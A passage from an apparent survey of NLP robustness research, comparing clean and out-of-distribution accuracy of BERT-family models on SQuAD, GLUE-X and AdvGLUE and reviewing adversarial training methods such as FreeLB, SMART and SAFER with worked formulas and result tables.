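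Clean accuracy is also a weak check on whether an earlier experiment has been reproduced. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* repeated an older BERT setup with newer software and used standard test accuracy to check that nothing important had changed. HANS accuracy could change even if the MNLI score matched.

### What one run supports

A single run is enough to estimate BERT's accuracy on a large standard test to within about half a point. It also shows how that checkpoint does on a challenge set, which a company needs to know before deploying that checkpoint. But it is weak evidence of how the training recipe does on challenge sets, because the next run may behave differently.

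Ginjala and colleagues use a simple threshold for comparing two systems with one run each. If each system's score has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. A gap must therefore exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ, to stand out from chance at the usual 95% level. With Zhou and colleagues' figures for BERT-base, that means:

- 0.7 points on MNLI
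- 1.6 points on AddSent
- 4.2 points on HANS
- 10.4 points on the numerical stress test

These thresholds are rough because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter. For subject-object swaps, McCoy and colleagues found a standard deviation of 17 points, which gives a threshold of 47, so comparing a single run of each system can't show much there.

Averaging several runs per system makes smaller differences detectable, because the standard error of the mean over n runs is σ / √n. Five runs would reduce it to about 0.7 points on HANS overall but only to 7.6 on the swaps. Bhargava and colleagues found a 15-point gap on HANS between two training programs. Variation between runs is too small to explain that gap, since the better program's scores had a standard deviation of 4 points over 16 runs.

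The same caution applies to much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model, reports that the variation among three runs that differed only in their seed was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested. Without the repeated runs, they could have mistaken a lucky seed for an improvement.

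## Comparisons across many models

Across dozens of models, those with higher clean accuracy usually also do better on text from other sources, and the relationship is nearly linear. Clean accuracy is a much weaker guide to which of two models with nearly equal scores will do better on that text, and the linear relationship fits adversarial tests less well.

### SQuAD models on four kinds of text

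Miller and colleagues built their four test sets with SQuAD's instructions, question-writing screen and hourly pay, adjusted for inflation. They matched SQuAD's paragraph lengths and collected roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions from each source, so the tests differ almost only in their text. They then ran more than 100 models, unchanged, as submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard.

The table gives the models' average loss, the F1 score of a leaderboard entry based on BERT-large, and the researchers' own F1 score. In the newspaper and Reddit rows, each F1 score is the SQuAD score minus the reported drop.

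| Source of the paragraphs | Mean drop in F1 | BERT-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | – | 92.7 | 95.1 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 90.8 | 92.4 |
| New York Times articles | 3.8 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 81.2 | 92.2 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 80.8 | 92.1 |

People lost three points at most, so harder questions can't account for most of what the models lost. Miller and colleagues tested other explanations. They calculated that if only the mix of answer types (names, numbers, phrases and so on) had changed, scores on Reddit would have fallen by two to three points, but they actually fell by 14. The grammatical distance between a question and the sentence that answers it predicted a drop of 1.9 points, and the kinds of reasoning that the questions need explained almost nothing. Models lost less on questions where all the annotators gave the same answer,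 but it is still unclear why Reddit and Amazon are so much harder than the New York Times.

Miller and colleagues plotted models' SQuAD scores against their scores on four new tests, and the points for each test lay close to a line. The slopes were 0.92 for new Wikipedia text, 1.02 for newspaper text, 1.19 for Reddit posts and 1.36 for Amazon reviews. The slope of 1.36 means that a model one point better than another on SQuAD was, on average, 1.36 points better on the reviews, so better models lost less. An older model with an F1 of 77.2 on SQuAD lost 21.0 points on the reviews, while BERT-large lost 11.9. Years of work on the SQuAD leaderboard therefore also brought large gains on text that nobody was tuning for.

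R² measures how closely the points follow a line, as the share of the variation in the second score that the line accounts for. It was 0.99 for new Wikipedia articles, 0.97 for the newspaper, 0.91 for Reddit and 0.89 for Amazon. The same models were also tested on AddSent and AddOneSent, two adversarial versions of SQuAD that add a misleading sentence to each paragraph. The slopes were about 1.5, but R² was only 0.73 for AddSent and 0.79 for AddOneSent. On the logit scale, which stretches differences near 100, R² for AddSent rose to 0.82, still well below the 0.94 or more for the differently sourced tests.

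### Which models leave the line

Awadalla and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. Each model was tested on SQuAD, and all but the zero-shot ones had first learned from its training set. The second score was the average F1 on 15 other question-answering datasets, including Miller and colleagues' four and others based on news articles, school exams, trivia, film plots and medical papers.

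Fully fine-tuned models followed the same trend between clean and robust accuracy, whether they were encoders such as BERT, text generators such as GPT-2 or models that combine the two. Within the BERT and GPT-2 families, the number of parameters was not strongly related to effective robustness, the distance above the trend. Training only a small part of the weights did not change effective robustness either.

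Two fine-tuning methods meant to improve robustness, FreeLB and RXF, also stayed on the trend. A method on the trend can still raise robust accuracy, since improving the SQuAD score tends to improve the other scores too, but Awadalla and colleagues found no gain beyond that. Their tests contain no deliberately altered text, so they don't show how the two methods perform against attacks.

Three groups of models lay above the trend:

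- models that answered with no SQuAD training at all,
- models that saw only a few worked examples in their input,
- models fine-tuned on a small number of SQuAD questions to write out the answer as text, instead of marking where it starts and ends.

Their advantage is smaller than it first appears. The best fully fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD than the best model that relied on worked examples, and about the same on the other datasets. The model that relied on worked examples therefore has much higher effective robustness, but choosing it would bring no gain in accuracy. In the third group, raising the number of training questions from 16 to 1,024 improved the SQuAD score of GPT-style models but lowered their effective robustness. All three methods depend on generating text, so they are of little use to someone fine-tuning BERT in the ordinary way.

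Miller and colleagues also tested models trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best of these, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon and lay well above the line, but many of the others gained little or nothing from the extra data.

Awadalla and colleagues mostly used a single training run per model, but when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with different seeds, they found no substantial difference in average effective robustness. That fits the earlier evidence on test sets with varied, naturally written questions.

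### GLUE tasks on text from other sources

GLUE-X is the closest equivalent for GLUE. Yang and colleagues tested 19 fine-tuned models, plus GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on 15 datasets that share label types with eight GLUE tasks. For example, models trained on MRPC's news sentences were tested on question pairs from QQP and posts from Twitter, and models trained on CoLA were tested on sentences from high-school English exams. One of the 15 datasets is HANS, so not all of the test data is ordinary text.

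| | Clean GLUE average | GLUE-X average | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 89.18 | 74.62 | 16.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.83 | 71.62 | 18.5% |
| T5-large | 87.70 | 72.81 | 17.0% |
| BERT-large | 83.26 | 65.80 | 21.0% |
| BERT-base | 82.08 | 64.10 | 21.9% |
| DistilBERT-base | 80.21 | 61.94 | 22.8% |
| People | 87.10 | 80.14 | 8.0% |

ELECTRA-large was best on both averages, and DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, was near the bottom on both. Across the 19 fine-tuned models, the two averages have a correlation of 0.96 (R² = 0.93). The clean scores are slightly too high because Yang and colleagues chose each model's settings and best checkpoint on the same data they used to compute the scores.

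No model matched the human annotators on data from the new sources, although three scored higher than them on clean GLUE. The human GLUE-X average is reported as both 80.1 and 81.3 because there are two published versions of the human scores on RTE, MRPC and QQP. The human average is higher than every model's with either version.

GPT-3.5, given one worked example per label and no fine-tuning, averaged 78.4 on clean items and 66.9 on GLUE-X. Yang and colleagues give its drop as 11.49, which is in points, but they give the fine-tuned models' drops as percentages of the clean score. As a percentage, GPT-3.5's drop was 14.7%, slightly smaller than ELECTRA-large's, but its GLUE-X score was almost eight points lower.

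### What a one-point lead predicts

An R² of 0.9 between clean and robust accuracy is high mainly because the comparison includes both very good and very poor models. Among models of similar quality, the fitted line predicts only a small difference in robust accuracy, and the scatter around the line can easily be larger.

Suppose the scatter follows a normal curve. If two models' clean scores differ by d points, and clean scores across all the models have a standard deviation of σ, the chance that the better one on the clean test is also better on the second test is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below

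z = d / (√2 × σ) × √(R² / (1 − R²))

The slope of the line drops out, because for a given R² a steeper line also means proportionally more scatter. Miller and colleagues' summary tables show models from 77 to 95 on SQuAD, so a σ of five points is a reasonable guess. It gives these chances:

| Second test | R² | Clean lead of 1 point | Clean lead of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.99 | 92% | over 99% |
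| New York Times articles | 0.97 | 79% | over 99% |
| Reddit posts | 0.91 | 67% | 99% |
| Amazon product reviews | 0.89 | 66% | 98% |
| AddOneSent | 0.79 | 61% | 91% |
| AddSent | 0.73 | 59% | 88% |

A one-point lead on SQuAD is good evidence that a model will also lead on more Wikipedia questions, but weak evidence that it will lead on product reviews. On AddSent, using that lead to predict the better of two models is barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

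Among the 19 fine-tuned models in the GLUE-X results, 29 pairs have clean averages within one point of each other, excluding one exact tie. In nine of those pairs (31%), the model with the lower clean average scored higher on GLUE-X, which tests models on data from new sources. Of the 141 pairs further apart, only five were reversed, and all five involve T5-small, which did unusually well on the new sources. BERT-base has a higher clean average than GPT2-medium and ELECTRA-small but scores lower than both on GLUE-X.

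Individual models can also depart from the line by much more than a normal distribution would predict. XLNet and XLNet-123, two versions of the same pretrained model, scored 95.1 and 94.9 on SQuAD. On Amazon reviews they scored 81.7 and 85.7, and XLNet fell from first place to fifth. On the New York Times set, where nearly every other model stayed close to the line, XLNet lost almost ten points of F1 and 40 points of exact match. The much larger loss in exact match suggests that many of its answers overlapped the right one without being identical to it. Miller and colleagues standardised unusual punctuation characters to check whether they were the cause, but the drop remained.

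For the same reason, the general trend doesn't show that a new fine-tuning method that adds half a point to a GLUE average is also more robust. The trend reflects the moves from BiDAF to BERT to XLNet, which changed scores by five or ten points and came with new pretraining and more data.

### Gaps that have closed

For some combinations of training and test data, the drop in accuracy has almost disappeared. Gupta and colleagues collected 101 pairings of a training set with a test set from 177 papers from 2020 to 2022. The test sets included both text from other sources and challenge sets. They fine-tuned their 19 models on the training sets. In 14 pairings, at least one model scored above 90% on the clean test and lost no more than three points on text from another source. The table gives some of the pairings from their results.

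| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | T5-11B | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | T5-11B | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | GPT-2 | 90.8 | 90.2 |
| IMDB | Amazon | RoBERTa-large | 92.4 | 94.9 |
| MNLI | SNLI | T5-11B | 91.5 | 90.2 |

Four of these five are sentiment tasks. The Rotten Tomatoes pairing barely changes the source, because SST-2's sentences come from the same collection of reviews. The criterion is also lenient, since one model out of 19 is enough to meet it. None of the 19 is BERT, but BERT-large would have come close on sentiment. It scored 93.5 on SST-2 and averaged 91.5 on reviews from four other sites in Yang and colleagues' tables.

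Large drops remained in almost all the pairings for two other tasks, paraphrase recognition and checking claims against evidence, and in inference on DNLI, which is built from dialogue. No reading comprehension model that scored above 90 F1 on its own test kept that level on other tests. Among models with at least 85 F1 on the clean test, the best score on NewsQA's news questions was 66.6, almost 25 points below the same model's clean score.

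Gupta and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using the 14 solved pairings to study robustness. For models trained on MNLI, they consider SNLI and MNLI's mismatched genres solved. GLUE-X includes both of these test sets and leaves out DNLI, so a good GLUE-X score for a model trained on MNLI partly reflects performance on easy tests.

Some of the closed gaps were small for BERT from the start. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-base only on MNLI pairs from telephone conversations. It scored 81.4% on new telephone pairs, 82.3% on pairs from letters and 80.8% on pairs from face-to-face conversations. All three genres came from one data collection with the same instructions, which probably affects accuracy more than whether the text was spoken or written.

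The main comparison was with older kinds of model. On STS-B, the models were trained on pairs of image captions and tested on pairs of video captions. The score of an LSTM, a type of network common before BERT, fell by more than 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. Across seven datasets, scores usually fell less for models pretrained in BERT's way than for older ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea that pretrained models are more robust simply because they are more accurate. When they trained sentiment classifiers on IMDB reviews, old and new models had similar clean scores, but their accuracy on SST-2 varied a good deal. Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller gaps between clean and robust accuracy than smaller versions did. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more data than BERT, did better, so Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that the amount and variety of pretraining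 text matter. Clean and robust accuracy can therefore be less closely related in a comparison that includes models without pretraining than in one limited to BERT and its successors.

### Where the line bends or reverses

An average over Awadalla and colleagues' 15 datasets can hide different patterns on individual ones. On DROP, whose questions often need counting or arithmetic, scores rose slowly until models reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD and quickly after that, so extrapolating from weak models would have badly underestimated strong ones. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with search results, fine-tuned models improved much less with progress on SQuAD than they did on the other datasets. Models that answered without fine-tuning also lost their usual advantage on SearchQA, except for the large GPT-J and OPT-175B.

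Clean and robust accuracy are positively correlated on both MRPC and QQP across the 19 models in Yang and colleagues' tables, although their paper reports an inverse relationship on MRPC. The correlation between the clean MRPC score and the score on QQP and Twitter pairs is about 0.6, and the equivalent for QQP is about 0.7. Both are much weaker than the 0.96 for the averages, and individual models still diverge widely. T5-small scored 89.1 on MRPC and 71.6 on the other sources, while ELECTRA-base scored 91.1 and 59.5. Choosing ELECTRA-base over T5-small for its clean score would therefore have meant scoring 12 points lower on the new text.

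Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that a real reversal can be expected when the model memorises wrong labels in its training data and the data also contain many features that are irrelevant to the task or only happen to correlate with the answer.

Their proof concerns a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to whether the sum is positive or negative. The change of source affects only the irrelevant features. For an example that the classifier gets right with a positive sum, they show that the chance of an error on the new source is at least

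1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = n × (τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

Here n is the number of irrelevant features with a non-zero weight, and τ and M are the smallest and largest of those weights in absolute value. In the new source, these features shift towards the wrong answer by γ on average, with a spread of σ. C is the highest sum the classifier gives any example, and the bound applies only if C is at most nτγ.

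Suppose every irrelevant weight is 0.1, γ and σ are both 1, and C is 2. With 25 irrelevant features, Γ is 0.5 and the error rate on the new source is at least 39%. With 50, Γ is 9 and the model misclassifies almost every such example. The clean score need not change. To fit a mislabelled example, a model has to use the features that distinguish it, and most of those are irrelevant. Adding training data with the same share of wrong labels gives the model more mislabelled examples to memorise. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, more data raised clean accuracy and lowered accuracy on the new source.

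They also tested real networks on images. In one experiment, a digit's colour was a clue to its label, and the clue was weaker in the shifted test set. Models with higher clean accuracy had higher shifted accuracy when few labels were wrong, but lower shifted accuracy when many were. In another experiment, they trained more than 400 models on satellite photographs and applied label noise with a probability of 0.5. Clean and shifted accuracy were again negatively related among models that had fitted all the noisy labels. Among models that had stopped short of a perfect fit, for example because of early stopping, the relationship was still positive, though weaker than with clean labels.

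Fine-tuned BERT meets both conditions to some extent. MNLI has shortcuts and some doubtful labels, and the BERT that Sagawa and colleagues trained for 20 passes got almost all its training examples right. But the satellite experiment had far more noise than GLUE or SQuAD, and most people fine-tune BERT for about three passes. None of the large language surveys found a general reversal. The risk is highest for someone who trains for a long time on cheaply collected labels.

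Sanyal and colleagues cite earlier work that found the relationship is curved rather than linear when the second test changes the mix of groups within the data. Measuring worst-group accuracy on MNLI is an extreme case of such a change.

### Adversarial tests and differently sourced tests

A model can rank very differently on the two kinds of robustness. ELECTRA-large led GLUE-X but came second to last among the six ordinarily fine-tuned models on Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE). The next table compares four models on the five tasks that both benchmarks cover. The first two columns are averages calculated from Yang and colleagues' task scores, and the AdvGLUE column comes from separately fine-tuned copies of the models.

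| Model | Clean GLUE | Other sources (GLUE-X) | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 91.7 | 81.6 | 41.7 |
| T5-large | 91.8 | 81.1 | 56.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.7 | 80.8 | 50.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.3 | 75.6 | 33.7 |

The top three models are within a point of each other on other sources but 15 points apart on AdvGLUE. ELECTRA's lead over RoBERTa on GLUE-X shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.8 when only the five tasks in AdvGLUE are compared. Half of the full lead came from CoLA, which is not in AdvGLUE. ELECTRA scored 37.9 on that task and RoBERTa scored 25.9.

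The tests also differ in where their items come from. GLUE-X uses whole datasets compiled for other purposes, so models face ordinary text with unfamiliar topics and styles. AdvGLUE consists mainly of altered GLUE items that fooled BERT and RoBERTa. A model that handles new topics well can still do badly on misspelt words.

That doesn't fully explain ELECTRA's result. Its AdvGLUE average is low because of MNLI and RTE, but on GLUE-X it scored 76.9 on MNLI and 78.7 on RTE. The GLUE-X tests for RTE include HANS, and BERT-large scored only 65.0 on them. ELECTRA therefore has no general weakness at inference, and it seems less prone than BERT to the shortcut that HANS exposes. Either the alterations in AdvGLUE hurt it badly, or something went wrong in the AdvGLUE evaluation. Running the same copy of the model on both benchmarks would help to decide between these explanations.

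There is little direct evidence on large generative models. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, compared two sizes of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) with Mixtral. They measured adversarial robustness with attacked instructions and with AdvGLUE++, and robustness to new sources with 300 product reviews from Flipkart and 100 medical diagnosis cases. They also tested two methods that use a language model to clean up the input first, one designed for attacks and the other for unfamiliar text.

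The two kinds of robustness were unrelated in the smaller Llama, moved in opposite directions in the larger one and rose together in Mixtral. In the larger Llama, the clean-up designed for attacks lowered accuracy under attacked instructions from 77.4% to 58.3% but raised accuracy on Flipkart from 75.7% to 80.5%. In Mixtral, the same method raised accuracy from 80.2% to 85.5% under attacked instructions and from 80.7% to 84.7% on Flipkart.

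These results can't support a general conclusion. Each model contributes only three or four scores per benchmark, and the reported correlation is the slope of a line through the rescaled scores. With 100 medical cases, a score near 40% has a standard error of about five points. One score also looks like a misprint. For the smaller Llama on the medical cases, the table gives 60.0% accuracy but 16.0% recall, although the two figures match in every other entry. If 16.0% is right, the finding that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated in that model may change.

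Robustness to one new source of text also does not guarantee robustness to another. Boglioni and colleagues found this for natural language inference after removing the part of each score that clean accuracy predicts. The 0.96 correlation in GLUE-X and the close linear fits for SQuAD mostly reflect that part. It cannot help a team choose between models of similar clean accuracy, so the team needs to test them on text like its own.

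## Training for robustness and its effect on both scores

Training a model to resist altered inputs can raise both clean and robust accuracy, lower both, or move them in opposite directions, depending on the method. Slightly shifting the model's word vectors during training usually raises clean accuracy a little but gives little protection against word swaps in real text. Training on sentences that an attack has altered protects much better against attacks, but in one comparison it lowered BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2 by 5 to 13 points.

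### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the model's loss on the training examples as written. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst nearby version of each example. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, start from the standard min-max objective:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the model f, X for the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words), y for the correct label and L for the loss. The inner part searches for the shift δ, no longer than ε, that raises the loss the most. The outer part adjusts θ to keep the loss low despite that shift.

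The words themselves never change. Zhu and colleagues work on the vectors because replacing a word can change the correct label, which is hard to rule out without asking people. They assume that a very small shift leaves the label alone. Their method, FreeLB, handles each batch of examples in four steps:

1. Start from a small random δ.
2. Run the shifted input through the model and calculate how the loss responds to δ and to each parameter.
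3. Move δ a distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to that length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, then update the parameters once, using the average of all K calculations.

Suppose the input is a single word represented by a vector of two numbers, ε is 0.10, α is 0.05, δ starts at zero, and the loss always rises fastest in the direction (3, 4). The first move takes δ to (0.03, 0.04), and the second takes it to (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.10. A third would take it to (0.09, 0.12), which has length 0.15 and exceeds ε, so the method shrinks it back to (0.06, 0.08). Each training update needs K passes through the model instead of one.

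FreeLB raised BERT-base's official GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4. The largest gain was on RTE, from 66.4 to 70.1, while the two MRPC scores fell by about a point. To measure robustness, Zhu and colleagues calculated how much the loss could increase within a small distance of each development example. For RoBERTa-large on CoLA, FreeLB reduced the median increase from 0.00061 to 0.00014. The smaller increase shows greater stability in the vector space, but this measure doesn't test the model on altered text.

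Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, also shift the embeddings, but they compare the model's output on the shifted input with its output on the original rather than with the correct label:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of [ max over small shifts of D(f(x̃), f(x)) ]

D measures the distance between two sets of label probabilities (the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.8 on the shifted version, D is about 0.08; if the second probability is 0.6, D is about 0.54. SMART has a second penalty, which discourages the model's outputs from moving too far from those of the previous training step.

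SMART raised BERT-base's development-set accuracy from 84.5 to 85.6 on MNLI and from 63.5 to 71.2 on RTE. Either of its two penalties alone was enough for the RTE gain, with a score of 70.8 without the smoothness penalty and 71.2 without the other. Much of the gain on small datasets therefore seems to come from steadier training, which almost any constraint on the model can provide.

Jiang and colleagues tested robustness on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool earlier models. After training on four inference datasets, including ANLI, RoBERTa-large scored 53.7 with ordinary fine-tuning and 57.1 with SMART. Nearly all the gain came from ANLI's third round, where the score rose from 44.4 to 50.3. On the first round, the score fell from 73.8 to 72.4.

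### SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT on Adversarial GLUE

Wang and colleagues tested four models trained for robustness on AdvGLUE, the filtered set of altered GLUE items and handwritten tests. One used InfoBERT, a third method that perturbs embeddings during training. The first two score columns give the averages after ordinary fine-tuning and after robustness training. The task columns show the change in AdvGLUE score, in points.

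| Model and training | Clean average | AdvGLUE average | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, SMART | 85.76 → 85.70 | 33.68 → 30.29 | −7.8 | −2.8 | −2.3 | −5.2 | +1.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, SMART | 91.44 → 92.62 | 50.21 → 53.71 | −7.6 | −4.4 | +25.0 | −0.3 | +4.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, FreeLB | 91.44 → 92.28 | 50.21 → 50.47 | +3.2 | −15.6 | +16.8 | +9.8 | −12.8 |
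| RoBERTa-large, InfoBERT | 91.44 → 89.06 | 50.21 → 46.04 | −10.9 | +0.6 | −5.9 | +2.4 | −7.0 |

SMART raised both of RoBERTa's averages, but the robust gain of 3.5 points came entirely from RTE. The mean over the other four tasks fell by 1.9 points. RTE is the smallest task in AdvGLUE, with 304 test items, so its 25-point gain amounts to 76 more correct answers. On SST-2, which has 1,420 items, RoBERTa got 108 fewer right with SMART than without it. Over all 4,978 items, it got about 70 to 100 fewer right, and the robust average rose only because it counts each task equally.

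The breakdown by type of perturbation has the same problem, because each figure is a mean over tasks. SMART seems to help RoBERTa with every kind of word change, by 1 to 13 points, but a 25-point gain on RTE alone would raise a five-task mean by five points. Only the gain on words from a knowledge base, almost 13 points, is much larger than five.

FreeLB barely changed RoBERTa's average robust score because large gains and losses on individual tasks cancelled out. RoBERTa trained with FreeLB lost 16 points on MNLI and 13 on QQP, but gained 17 on RTE and 10 on QNLI. It also did worse than ordinary RoBERTa on four of the five kinds of word change, even though FreeLB trains against shifts in word vectors. Those shifts were probably too small to represent replacing one word with another.

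With SMART, BERT's clean average stayed level and its robust average fell by 3.4 points. InfoBERT lowered both of RoBERTa's averages, although Wang and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best scores on both tests. These figures are weak evidence about any one method, because they come without a spread between runs, and fine-tuning runs can differ a good deal on small tasks such as RTE. In this one comparison, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's clean average by 0.8 points and left its robust average almost unchanged. In the earlier survey of question answering, FreeLB added no robustness beyond what the trend across models predicted.

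### Training on sentences that an attack has altered

Another approach is to run an attack during training and add the altered sentences to the training data with their original labels. Hou and colleagues compared the two approaches using BERT-base and SST-2. Their attack, TextGrad, has access to the model's parameters and uses gradients to choose together which words to change and what to replace them with, with a penalty for unnatural text. The table gives accuracy on unaltered sentences, under four attacks, and on the SST-2 part of AdvGLUE. TRADES is a training method that adds a penalty similar to SMART's.

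| Training | Clean | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE | AdvGLUE | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 12.5 | 30.6 | 15.5 |
| FreeLB | 93.5 | 7.3 | 26.2 | 14.7 | 18.8 | 27.8 | 19.0 |
| On TextFooler's sentences | 88.2 | 16.0 | 49.7 | 20.8 | 19.8 | 54.9 | 32.2 |
| On TextGrad's sentences | 80.4 | 50.6 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 41.1 | 53.5 | 41.3 |
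| On TextGrad's sentences, with TRADES | 81.5 | 55.9 | 35.5 | 32.0 | 39.4 | 51.4 | 42.9 |

FreeLB maintained clean accuracy and raised mean robust accuracy by 3.4 points, mostly from gains under TextFooler. Training on real altered sentences raised mean robust accuracy by 17 to 27 points but lowered clean accuracy. The means in the last three rows are inflated because each includes the attack used to train that model. When TextGrad and AdvGLUE are excluded, the TextGrad-trained model still averaged 34% accuracy under the other three attacks, compared with 14% for ordinary BERT.

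Whether the gain in robust accuracy justifies the loss in clean accuracy depends on the share of inputs that are attacked. The TextGrad-trained model loses 12.7 points on ordinary sentences and gains 25.8 on attacked ones, so it is more accurate overall only if at least a third of inputs are attacked. For the model trained on TextFooler's sentences, the threshold is 23%. Few sentiment classifiers face that many attacks, though a spam filter might.

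Some of the loss in clean accuracy may come from wrong labels. The attacks could change up to a quarter of the words in a sentence, and people often find that such changes alter the meaning. If an attack removes the praise from a positive sentence but the label stays positive, the model learns a mistake that can carry over to ordinary sentences.

Turbal and colleagues got a less consistent result in 2025. They fine-tuned BERT on hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, with and without making 10% of the training data adversarial. They tested the model on each dataset right after training on it, and on all three again at the end. The attack, A2T, swaps words for synonyms and uses gradients to identify which words matter most.

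| Test | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, at once | 78.1 | 75.8 | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| Political bias, at once | 69.5 | 69.2 | 45.6 | 48.2 |
| Gender bias, at once | 70.9 | 68.8 | 50.3 | 48.4 |
| Hate speech, at the end | 69.9 | 69.8 | 55.0 | 52.5 |
| Political bias, at the end | 62.4 | 68.2 | 45.2 | 48.9 |
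| Gender bias, at the end | 70.6 | 68.6 | 47.3 | 50.3 |

Adversarial training lowered both scores in three rows, raised both in one, and raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy in two. Turbal and colleagues write that it strengthened the model most on the first dataset, hate speech, but robust accuracy fell in both tests on that dataset. Most of the differences are too small to interpret, because each test has 1,000 items, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about two points. Gender bias came last in the sequence, so both tests on it should have used the same model, yet with ordinary training, robust accuracy differed by 3.0 points between them.

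### Guarantees against synonyms, and their side effect

An attack finds only some of the damaging changes. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained models with a guarantee that covers every combination of allowed synonyms. A typical IMDB review has about 10³¹ such combinations, far too many to try. They therefore calculated a range for each number inside the network. If a word's possible replacements have values between 0.2 and 0.5 in one position, and the next layer multiplies that position by −2, the result must lie between −1.0 and −0.4. Carrying these ranges through to the output gives an upper limit on the loss, and training lowers

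(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit on the worst loss

The setting κ determines how much weight ordinary accuracy gets relative to guaranteed robustness. On IMDB, accuracy under adversarially chosen word substitutions was 8% with ordinary training, 35% when the training data included altered reviews, and 75% with training for guaranteed robustness. These networks were small and predated BERT, and calculating the guarantee scales poorly to large pretrained models.

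SAFER, a later method that works with BERT, randomly replaces words with listed synonyms throughout training so that the model learns to give similar answers to all the versions. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) studied how this affects the opposite kind of error, in which a small change alters the correct answer but the model's prediction stays the same. They trained models on MNLI and ran two attacks on them. One replaces words with synonyms and succeeds if the prediction changes, while the other replaces one word with an antonym and succeeds if the prediction stays the same.

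Over 15 passes through the data, SAFER cut the synonym attack's success rate against BERT from 36% to 11%, but the antonym attack's success rate rose from 56% to 63%. In one example, a model correctly predicts that a sentence about employers driving entails "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles". After "employers" is changed to "employee", the model still predicts entailment with 99.5% confidence.

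Both effects arise because training for robustness teaches the model to ignore changes that are small by some measure of distance, and an antonym can be as close to the original word as a synonym. To address this, Chen and colleagues add two terms to the loss. One grows as the model's representation of the synonym version moves away from that of the original, and the other grows as the representation of the antonym version moves closer. The table gives MNLI results for their better variant, BAT-Triplet, averaged over three runs.

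| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

Models given balanced training fail far less often on antonyms than models trained with SAFER, but they keep less than half of SAFER's protection against synonyms. Neither method reduced BERT's clean accuracy by more than the variation between runs, but SAFER reduced RoBERTa's by 1.6 points.

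The antonym figures overstate the errors somewhat, since a single antonym doesn't always change the label. "The weather is bad, we should go out and have fun" still supports the claim that we should do something outdoors. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out neutral pairs.

A team that reported only clean accuracy and accuracy under a synonym attack would conclude that SAFER clearly improves BERT. The team would need a test like PAWS or a contrast set, where small edits change the answer, to see that the model also misses more changes in meaning.

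### More varied data and weighted groups

A model can also learn from better examples instead of perturbed ones. The adversarial SQuAD experiments showed that gains from extra data are more convincing if the test examples differ from the added ones.

Multi-task training is one way to add variety. Jiang and colleagues compared BERT-base with MT-DNN, a version trained on several GLUE tasks before being fine-tuned on one. MT-DNN scored 79.1 on RTE against BERT's 63.5, and 85.3 on MNLI against 84.5. With only 549 SNLI training examples, MT-DNN reached 82.1% and BERT 52.5%. With all 549,367 examples, the gap shrank to half a point, so variety seems to matter most when labelled examples are scarce.

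Challenge sets test models on examples where a shortcut learned in training fails, and the training data contain few such examples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues concluded in 2020 that pretrained models do well on these sets by generalising from those few examples. Multi-task training with suitable extra datasets improved this generalisation for inference and paraphrase models without lowering clean accuracy.

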